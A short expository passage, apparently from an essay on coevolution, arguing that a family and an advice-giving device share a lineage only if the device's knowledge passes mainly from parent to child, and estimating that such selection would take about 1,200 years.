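Suppose a device's advice helps one family raise more children, and each child receives a copy of what the device has learned. The advice then spreads with the family. If the company that makes the device gives the same advice to all its customers, the family loses its advantage, and the device's lineage is no longer tied to the family's. A joint lineage therefore requires some information to pass mainly from parent to child.

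Selection on such pairs would also be slow. Even pairs with a 10 per cent advantage would take about 48 human generations, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation, to grow from one in 100 to half the population. The device's contents would have to keep their advantage throughout that time.
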